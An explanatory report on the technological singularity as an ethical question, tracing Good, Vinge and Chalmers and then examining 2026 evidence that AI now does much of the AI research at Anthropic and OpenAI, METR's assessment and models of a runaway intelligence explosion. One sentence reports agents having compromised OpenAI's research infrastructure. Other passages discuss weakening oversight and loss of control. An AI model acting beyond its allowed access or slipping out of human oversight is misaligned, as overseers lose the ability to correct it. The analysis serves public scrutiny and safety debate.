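# The technological singularity as an ethical issue: whether AI that replaces human researchers should be feared or welcomed

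## What the singularity is and why it raises a moral question

The technological singularity is the hypothesised point at which artificial intelligence (AI) systems drive their own development and change goes beyond what people can predict or control. For decades the idea was discussed mostly in science fiction and by a handful of academics, but in 2026 several heads of technology companies said that the singularity had begun. Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, said so on a podcast in July and expected it to be "hugely positive", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, made a similar claim to economists and bankers at an International Monetary Fund meeting in October. Clark (2026), in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, foresaw "great wealth and potentially great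 peril".

Both men help build the systems they were talking about. If machines replace human AI researchers, it will be because other people decided to build such machines and hand the work over, so it is fair to ask whether they should.

### Good's argument of 1965

The best-known form of the idea comes from Irving John Good, a statistician at Oxford. Good (1965) began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by asserting that humanity's survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He meant a machine that could far outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. The usual word today is superintelligence, which means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

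Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdoes people at all such activities could design better machines than they can. Those machines would be better designers still, and each repetition of the process would leave people further behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", a phrase that now means a sharp acceleration of AI progress driven by AI itself, with years of advances compressed into months or less. Good concluded that after the first ultraintelligent machine, people would never need to invent anything again, so long as the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

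Whether people get any benefit from the explosion depends on that condition. The explosion could happen without it, since a machine that is not docile can design a successor just as well. Good also expected people to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so they would need its cooperation before they had any way to compel it.

Good knew that intelligent people thought the project pointless. B. V. Bowden had told British television viewers in 1962 that nobody should bother to build a machine with a man's intelligence, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would not be worth its cost, but thought it fairly probable that one costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent. He gave no calculation for the doubling. He also discussed a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better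 one because it fears losing its job. He answered that such a machine could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

Good was hopeful but unsure about whether the result would be welcome. He started from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested that the machine would be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. Yet he wrote of that value that "the sign is uncertain", and he raised the opposite possibility, that the human race would become redundant. Six years earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had described the alternatives as utopia or extermination, and had called it important to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

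Researchers now call that task alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, or what is good. The definition includes both because what developers intend may not be good. Altman expressed this difficulty by asking "aligned to whose values?" in an interview quoted in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026).

### Vinge's forecast

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, gave the idea its present name. The mathematician John von Neumann had earlier used "singularity" in conversation, but apparently about technical progress in general. Vinge considered greater-than-human intelligence essential to the idea. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) forecast that people would have the means to create such intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.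 Because AI enthusiasts had been promising things "in thirty years" for thirty years, Vinge also gave specific dates. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a range with four years left as of December 2026.

AI was only one of the routes he described. Large computer networks might "wake up", people might become superhuman through close links with computers, and biologists might improve the brain directly. He expected the same acceleration from every route and explained it by comparison with evolution. People can test an invention in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection, which has to try it out in the world. Minds that ran such tests much faster still would differ from us as much as we differ from other animals, and at that point "our models must be discarded".

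Vinge thought that Good had foreseen runaway growth in machine intelligence but missed its worst consequence. He wrote that the kind of machine Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. The comparison is slightly flawed, because rabbits did not build people or influence what people want. Vinge partly conceded this later in the same paper, where he wrote that humans have the freedom to set the initial conditions.

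### Chalmers's premises and what could block them

The philosopher David Chalmers rewrote the argument so that a critic would have to say which part of it is wrong. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's, "AI+" for intelligence beyond that of the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which he placed as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. The premises are these:

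1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

If all of Chalmers's premises hold, there will be superintelligence. He deliberately allowed for long timescales, so "before long" could mean within centuries and "soon after" within decades. This makes his claim easier to defend than Vinge's, though it is still a large one.

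He supported the first premise by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people, who have some, ought to be able to do it faster. The second premise depends on what he called extendible methods, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction already makes human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Programs and learning algorithms are extendible, because almost all of those written so far have left room for improvement. The third premise repeats Good's argument and requires the strong assumption that every gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a gain of 10% led only to a gain of 5%, and that to one of 2.5%, the gains would shrink towards zero.

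Chalmers showed that the argument for a singularity doesn't require intelligence to be one measurable thing, which answers a common objection. The argument can start from programming ability instead. If people can build a better programmer than themselves, better programmers can build better ones still, and the other abilities people care about grow along with programming, then those abilities explode too. The last assumption is the doubtful one, and it matters morally. Chalmers thought that skill in science might well grow along with programming, but was less ready to believe the same of happiness.

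Chalmers qualified each premise with the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Others are motivational: people may not want to build AI+, governments may forbid it, or the machines may see no advantage in making successors. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, though he was not confident that they would occur. His judgement suggests that the argument is more likely to fail because of what people and machines want than because of any limit set by physics or computation. Oddly, when he quotes Good's passage, he stops just before the condition about docility.

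### Three meanings of one word

Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that the founders of Stripe, a payments company, told their investors in a letter in August that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January. They also called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". It has at least three meanings.

One meaning of the term is runaway acceleration. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, described a period of technological change so fast and so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. In the extreme, mathematical version, computing speed doubles after every two years of work as experienced by the workers, who are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling would take two calendar years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, so the speed would pass every finite value within four years.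 Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity, since the model will stop fitting the facts before then.

"Singularity" can also mean a future that cannot be predicted. Vinge reported that science fiction writers, whose job is to extrapolate, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". This meaning conflicts with Kurzweil's picture of accelerating change. Eliezer Yudkowsky noted in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on the rival schools of thought about the singularity, that the strong form of the acceleration view has change following smooth curves, so it could therefore be forecast.

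The remaining meaning is the end of human primacy, when people are no longer the most capable thinkers and no longer lead the work that shapes their future. From here on, this report uses "singularity" mainly in that sense: people lose the lead in AI development, and as a result change outruns human prediction or control. The report uses a separate term, "intelligence explosion", for acceleration, because machines could take over the research and escape human control even at a modest pace.

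By this standard, much of the evidence people offered for the singularity in 2026 is irrelevant. Stripe told Kahn that new sign-ups had risen by 50% in a year and that incorporations through one of its products had more than doubled. Those figures show that AI makes it easier to start a business, but they don't show who designs AI. Clark's evidence is more relevant because he described AI as contributing to its own development, but the standard requires AI to drive that development. Sameer Singh, a computer scientist interviewed in Popular Science's *What happens if AI grows smarter than humans?*, objects that nobody can study the singularity empirically without a consistent definition, and that the topic draws resources away from harms AI already causes. A fixed definition partly answers his first objection. The second stands unless the singularity is likely or grave enough to deserve the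 attention.

### Assistants, staff and successors

"AI does AI research" can describe very different arrangements. In the mildest, AI assists human researchers. Good expected people and machines to work in close partnership before any ultraintelligent machine existed, with the machine providing speed and accuracy and the human providing imagination. He recalled a colleague saying in 1946 that a mathematician might use a computer as "rough paper". A researcher with such a tool still decides what to try and judges whether it worked.

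AI can also replace researchers while people continue to direct it. Clark told an audience in Bangkok that one human scientist could lead hundreds or thousands of AI scientists, according to *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The world has about ten million researchers today, and Clark said there could be a billion virtual ones. People would still set the goals and be able to stop the work, but nobody can closely read the work of a thousand colleagues, so human direction may weaken without anyone choosing to give it up.

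In the most extreme case, each AI system designs, trains and tests its successor without human help. People then influence the process only through the decisions they made beforehand and any power they have kept to stop it. If they lose that power too, the result is loss of control, which means people can no longer correct or stop the systems they have built.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building more capable successors, which do the same in turn. The term fits this last arrangement best, but Ord uses it for the whole range, from cases where humans do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it. That definition works for modeling growth rates, which is his purpose. It is too broad for the ethical question, because people could either keep or lose control at the same rate of progress. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures that are relevant to where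 they now fall in that range.

### Why it is a matter of choice

Vinge sometimes wrote about the singularity as though, like an eclipse, it could be predicted without asking whether it ought to happen. He argued that if it can happen, it will, even if every government understands the threat and is "in deadly fear of it", because each advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. Chalmers heard the same reasoning at West Point, the US military academy. When he asked cadets and staff whether the government might try to prevent AI+ because of the risks, the consensus was that it would not, since a foreign power would then be more likely to build it.

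This is a serious argument that anyone who proposes to abstain alone has to answer. But it predicts that people will build because they expect others to, so it fails if enough of them can agree to do otherwise and check that the agreement holds. Ord lists what they might agree on: careful monitoring, meaningful human control, monthly limits on the growth of capabilities, pauses at set levels, or bans on some approaches, whether by law, industry practice or company policy. Vinge himself was not consistently fatalistic. He wrote, "And yet ... we are the initiators", and compared the singularity to an avalanche set off by something small.

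So the ethical issue divides into three questions.

Whether the singularity would happen is partly a question about technology, and Chalmers's premises show where to look for the answer. The other questions matter even if the answer is not a confident yes. Chalmers held that a small chance of superintelligence is enough reason to think hard about it, because the consequences would be so large.

Chalmers distinguishes between how good the singularity would be for a particular person and those that person cares about, and how good it would be from a neutral standpoint. If machines replaced humanity entirely, that would plausibly be bad from the standpoint of the people replaced, but he sees a case that it would be good from the neutral one, at least if one ties the value of lives to intelligence and complexity. He also notes that some intellectual pursuits might come to seem pointless to the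 people who now devote their lives to them.

**Who may bring it about?** Even if the outcome would be good, the people who bring it about would need everyone's consent, just as a surgeon needs a patient's consent to an operation that would help. Good (1962) thought that there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. Competing companies are doing the work instead, and Clark, a co-founder of one, writes that he is trying to be clear about his "own culpability".

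## How much AI research AI now does at Anthropic and OpenAI

In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an account by Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro of how much of its own work the company had handed over to Claude, its AI model. They said Claude cannot yet design its own successor. Their main evidence came from inside the company. Tom's Hardware pointed out that nobody had audited this evidence and that the account appeared days after Anthropic filed to go public. A company about to sell shares has a reason to make its models look powerful. But Clark and Favaro qualified several of their most striking numbers themselves, mostly in footnotes.

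### Writing the code

By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared software, up from the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding tool Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have publicly said 90% or more, but they were including scripts and experimental code. The lower figure is more cautious because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's lines, and some of the code not credited to Claude came from automatic tools rather than people.

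Output per person has risen too. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Clark and Favaro wrote that this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Anthropic's staff don't fully agree about quality, but many thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

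None of this shows how much AI speeds up research, which is what matters for the singularity. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview, a model it had not yet released, than they would have with no AI at all. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, because earlier research had found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, calls a literal fourfold gain very unlikely. It would mean that Anthropic's AI was worth as much to the company as having staff who worked four times as fast without it, in meetings and in thinking as well as in coding.

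Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, was more impressed by the eightfold rise in code. Suppose that researchers once spent half their time coding and half on other work, and that every project needs the two in fixed proportion. Then even if coding took no time, they could finish only twice as many projects and write only twice as much code. Since code output rose eightfold, the other work can't limit researchers that strictly, and Kwa concluded that AI plausibly makes them more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. His argument is weakest in assuming that the extra code is worth having. One reader replied that making code easier to produce lets people test more product ideas but doesn't make good ideas turn up more often.

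### Running an experiment towards a fixed goal

Anthropic tests each model it releases by giving it code that trains a small AI system and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

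The 52-fold speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so it doesn't show that Anthropic now trains its models 52 times faster. Clark and Favaro warned readers not to treat it as a real-world gain. The comparison between models is sounder, because each one starts from the same code. The human figure is less useful, because it gives the time a person needs to reach a 4-fold speed-up but not how far that person could get in a month. Still, on a task where someone else has set both the goal and the measure of success, Claude went in eleven months from roughly matching what a good researcher does in a working day to far exceeding it.

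Claude has also improved on work that is harder to specify. On the most open-ended coding tasks, it succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. A weakness of this figure is that a copy of Claude decided which sessions counted as successes. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little text about the problem, and in about two hours it found the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimated that the same job would ordinarily take two to three days of work.

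### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tested how well Claude decides what to do next in AI research. It took real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on an open problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked out 129 moments when the researcher had chosen the wrong next step. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice.

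The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview reached 64% in April 2026. With only 129 cases, chance alone could move such a score by about eight points either way. The selection of cases matters more, because Anthropic chose moments where the human had done badly and any sensible suggestion could win. In the same test on 127 moments where the human's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

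If both rates held for the same model, it would win half the time, and so match its human colleagues overall, only if about two thirds of their decisions were wrong turns. Anthropic's researchers presumably make wrong turns less often than that. Clark and Favaro called the result an early signal that Claude's judgement is improving, and the rise from 51% to 64% supports this. They did not claim that Claude chooses better than people do.

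### The safety experiment of April 2026

Anthropic has gone furthest in handing over a whole research project in AI safety. In April 2026 it gave an open problem to a team of Claude agents, which are copies of the model that can act on their own over many steps. The problem was whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, and the weaker model stands in for those people.

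The score has a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. Researchers look for a training method that gets the strong model close to the ceiling when it has only the weak supervisor to learn from, and they measure success as the share of the gap recovered:

share recovered = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

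Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents recovered 97%. For example, if the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, the researchers would have reached about 65% and the agents more than 79%. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with one another, and they designed every experiment themselves.

The agents also worked for 800 hours in total, using about $18,000 of computing, while two people working forty hours each would have put in 80. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an agent gets more research done per hour than a person. That may hardly matter to a company deciding who should do the work, because it can start more agents whenever it likes and $18,000 is cheap for research.

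The other limits are more serious. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The winning method scored excellently on a small version of the problem but did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. Trying many things quickly also works best on problems with a numerical score, and much of alignment has no such score. Still, this experiment is the closest test so far of Good's hope that the machine would teach people how to control it.

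People also seem to be stepping back from the details of ordinary work. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the share of work done with only high-level human supervision had risen from 1% in March to 26% in August. This figure measures how closely people supervise the work and is only weak evidence of its quality. People can supervise a system less because they have come to trust it, or because it produces more than they have time to read.

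### OpenAI's interns

The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September and was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By "intern" OpenAI means a system that does clearly specified pieces of research while people direct it. Some of these pieces would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days.

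Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents together ran for fewer hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. The median researcher was then using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Staff also asked each other for help less often. Fewer people came to the office hours that some teams held for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

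These numbers measure activity, and an agent can be active without achieving anything. In November, OpenAI published something closer to a success rate in a follow-up also called *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier". It estimated that, without human help, its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

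The 46% makes the announcement about the intern look less impressive. An intern who finishes slightly under half of all half-day tasks alone needs a good deal of supervision. In OpenAI's September figures, too, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded. Models have done better on public tests. On METR's standard measure, the length of software task that a model completes half the time, Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. The two companies' models and tasks differ, so the exact gap means little, but real research seems considerably harder for agents than test problems of the same length.

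### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

All of these figures came from the companies themselves, and most concern how people work rather than whether the models are getting better faster. METR examined the second question at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

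The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. A multiple of 2 would mean that Anthropic now makes as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

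| What METR looked at | Recent progress as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement of most of the team, including evidence it could not publish | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

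The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that someone who saw only the public models could argue for a single jump with no lasting change of pace. METR offered two explanations for the figure of 1.4: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If Anthropic was merely slow before October 2025, part of the acceleration is Anthropic catching up.

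The finding also applies only to well-specified tasks like those in benchmarks. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) omitted that condition when it described Anthropic as developing its systems "twice as quickly as last year". METR was unsure how far the gains carry over to work without clear answers.

AI's share of the acceleration is harder to establish than the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. For October 2026, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If that guess and the 1.9 figure are both right, AI alone would have raised the rate of progress to about 1.7 times what it was. But METR published no calculation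 for the 80%, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed.

One reason to take METR's judgement seriously is that, according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR also disclosed that one member had discussed a job with Anthropic during the period and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work.

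METR's figure also helps make sense of the much larger ones. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. They merged eight times as much code. Yet the models improved at only about twice the old rate. A researcher can now set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days, but the training run takes as long as before. Researchers also run some experiments that they used to skip, perhaps for good reason.

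### The work that people keep

At both companies, AI now does much of the work of carrying out research: writing code, finding faults, monitoring training runs and improving a result once someone has defined it. People still choose the problems and decide which results to believe. OpenAI's staff also decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system, and high-level planning made up only a tiny part of its agents' output when the company sorted that output by type of work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers told METR of "signs of life". This is the arrangement Clark described in Bangkok, in which people direct a large staff of machines, and it falls short of the singularity because people still lead.

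Clark and Favaro take seriously the objection that people still do the part of research that matters most, which is setting its direction. They answer that AI rarely advances through great ideas. The Transformer, the design all current leading models rely on, was one, but such ideas come years apart. In between, researchers make a system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at this work. If people spend nearly all their time on direction while Claude does the rest, each of them directs far more research than before. The argument is persuasive about speed, although whether the acceleration could sustain itself is a separate question. It is less reassuring about control, because people who direct more research spend less time looking at each piece of it.

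As Anthropic's engineers began to produce more code, human review became the bottleneck, so an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. In a test on past changes, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that human engineers had missed and that later caused incidents on Anthropic's website for Claude. This improves safety, but it also means that AI has begun to take over judging results, one of the two jobs that remain with people. Claude judged whether its own coding sessions had succeeded and whether its research suggestions were better than a human's, and OpenAI used an AI classifier to score its agents. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

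People can still stop the work when they notice a problem. On 20 July 2026, after OpenAI discovered that agents had already compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks.

### What outsiders cannot check

METR had wider access than outsiders usually get, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers when information had been removed and whether a finding depended on it. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and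 making them safe. It did so halfway through, before METR had reached any conclusion.

In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) lists METR's lack of unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models among the weaknesses of the assessment. According to Brinsa, METR had not asked to try those models.

Earlier reviews also had problems. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found that the company's evidence did not adequately show this. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* added that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed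 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, but the reviewers had worked only from the company's internal report. METR had seen much more by the November review, which was heavily redacted.

The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report left out details that METR saw in the private version, according to Brinsa. The public version said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the private figures for one leading indicator. It thought the public would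 have learned more if Anthropic had described the result as about two rather than under two.

In Anthropic's defence, the public sentence matched its best estimate, and Anthropic also expressed some doubt publicly. Benzinga (2026) reported at the time that Anthropic had lowered its confidence in the assessment because its most concrete tests were saturating, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for further gains to show. Even so, someone who reads "not yet" will imagine a wider margin than 1.97 leaves.

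The number matters because Anthropic has tied a formal threshold to it, and the company also holds the evidence about whether it has reached that threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the rule, which comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy for managing the dangers of its models. Anthropic counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" when it observes or expects capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and when automation is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. She concludes from the published findings that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In a filing for its share sale that same week, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated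 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic says that the redacted details could help other developers go faster, and if a faster race is dangerous, publishing them would be irresponsible. The details are also worth a lot of money to Anthropic, so an outsider can't tell whether safety or commercial interest decided a particular redaction. The argument against publishing also doesn't explain why nobody in public office should see the material. In November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked about the redactions. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee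 the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. The letter included no offer of a confidential reading. Mowshowitz, who accepted the redactions as necessary for having any report at all, thinks that the US Congress should ask for the full version.

If companies need the public's consent before they hand AI research to machines, they owe the public an account of what the handover involves and how far it has already gone. But Anthropic will not release most of the evidence that METR found most informative about how far it has gone. OpenAI argues that the law should require companies, including itself, to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement in public. Such a law would help only if someone other than the companies decided what they could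 leave out.

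## Would automated research make AI progress run away?

By METR's estimate, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast by October 2026 as they had before. This would become an intelligence explosion only if the acceleration fed itself, so that each better model brought the next improvement sooner. In September, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) concluded in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that this could happen, though they call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped found modern AI and now warn about it, as well as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Anthropic's Clark. So some of the people trying to automate AI research agree with some of their critics that AI progress might run away.

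### How the loop would work

AI systems that can do research enlarge a company's workforce. The larger workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. Older technologies also helped to improve themselves, as when faster chips ran better software for designing chips, but people still did most of the work. AI systems would do a growing share of the research, and all of it once research is fully automated.

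Chan and colleagues focus on software, meaning the algorithms, data and code that go into a model. A company can use a better model for research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. They therefore ask what would happen if software improved while the stock of chips stayed roughly the same.

Even at the start, the automated workforce would be very large. OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). In one test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens per run of up to eight hours. At that rate, ten trillion tokens are enough for about 20 million working days of research every day. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, giving a workforce of 2 million to 200 million, while frontier companies employ thousands of human researchers.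 The estimate assumes that an AI with expert ability would cost no more to run than today's models. It also treats researchers as interchangeable, though Chan and colleagues accept that even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius.

They describe four frictions that could slow the loop:

- **Diminishing returns.** Researchers find the easy ideas first, and when many work at once they duplicate each other's efforts.
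- **Computing power and data.** Researchers need chips to run experiments and data to train on.
- **Hard-to-automate tasks.** If people still have to do part of the work, that part may hold up the rest.
- **Slow processes.** Some steps take a long time however many researchers a company has. Training a leading model can take three months or more.

### Returns to research effort

Economists summarize the first friction with one number, the returns to research effort, or r. It is the number of times software capability doubles when the total research input so far doubles once. If r is 2, doubling that input quadruples capability.

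Suppose that AI does all the research, so that doubling capability also doubles the workforce. Each new doubling of capability then requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many researchers are available to do it. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers gives the change in time:

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r − 1)

This simple version assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much work in a month and that chips never run short. If the first doubling takes six months, the results are as follows.

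| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, a 1,024-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | about 27 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times as long | about 26 months |

If r is 0.7, ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress slows. If r is 1, the two effects balance. If r is 1.5, the first doubling takes 6 months, the second 4.8 and the third 3.8. Each doubling takes about 0.794 times as long as the one before, so an endless series of them would take a total of 6 ÷ (1 − 0.794), or about 29 months.

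No real process can double forever. Hardware can only run so fast, and researchers have to solve some problems before the next ones make sense. So r must eventually fall from 1.5 to below 1, but the formula doesn't show when. If r fell after two doublings, the world would have got roughly a normal year's progress slightly early. If it fell after ten, software would have become a thousand times better in little more than two years. Both sides accept that a limit exists but disagree about how far away it is.

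### What the estimates of r are worth

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research. An r above 1 means getting out more than one puts in, as they explain in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Their central estimates ran from 1.2 to 1.9.

Chan and colleagues used the averages from this work to calculate how fast progress would accelerate after full automation. Each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last. They started from a first doubling of 4.5 months, roughly the time software improvements alone now take to double the efficiency of training. Nine doublings would then take about 17 months, and by the end progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. These estimates assume that r stays at its current value and that none of the other frictions slows progress.

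The 90% intervals around the central estimates for the three subfields are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. In two of the three subfields, the data are compatible with progress that fades.

The calculation also implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by about 2.6. This looks odd, because duplicated effort should keep output from fully doubling. Ord, following the standard economic model, assumes that output can at most double. If r keeps its average value of about 1.4 and doubling the researchers exactly doubles their output, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. That delay is modest, so the uncertainty about r matters far more.

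The raw data are poor too. Ho and Whitfill had no record of how much work went into each subfield, so they counted the people who had published papers in it. Computing power was also growing fast in the same years, so some apparent gains in software may have come from bigger machines. If so, r would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing. Most studies also leave out improvements that companies make after a model's main training, which biases the estimate downward. Economists have checked these equations against industries that grow by a few percent a year, not against anything close to a tenfold acceleration.

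Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had already concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. This adds less support than it seems to, because Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote it, also co-wrote the September paper. The field is small, and much of it relies on the same few datasets.

### Chips, bottlenecks and waiting time

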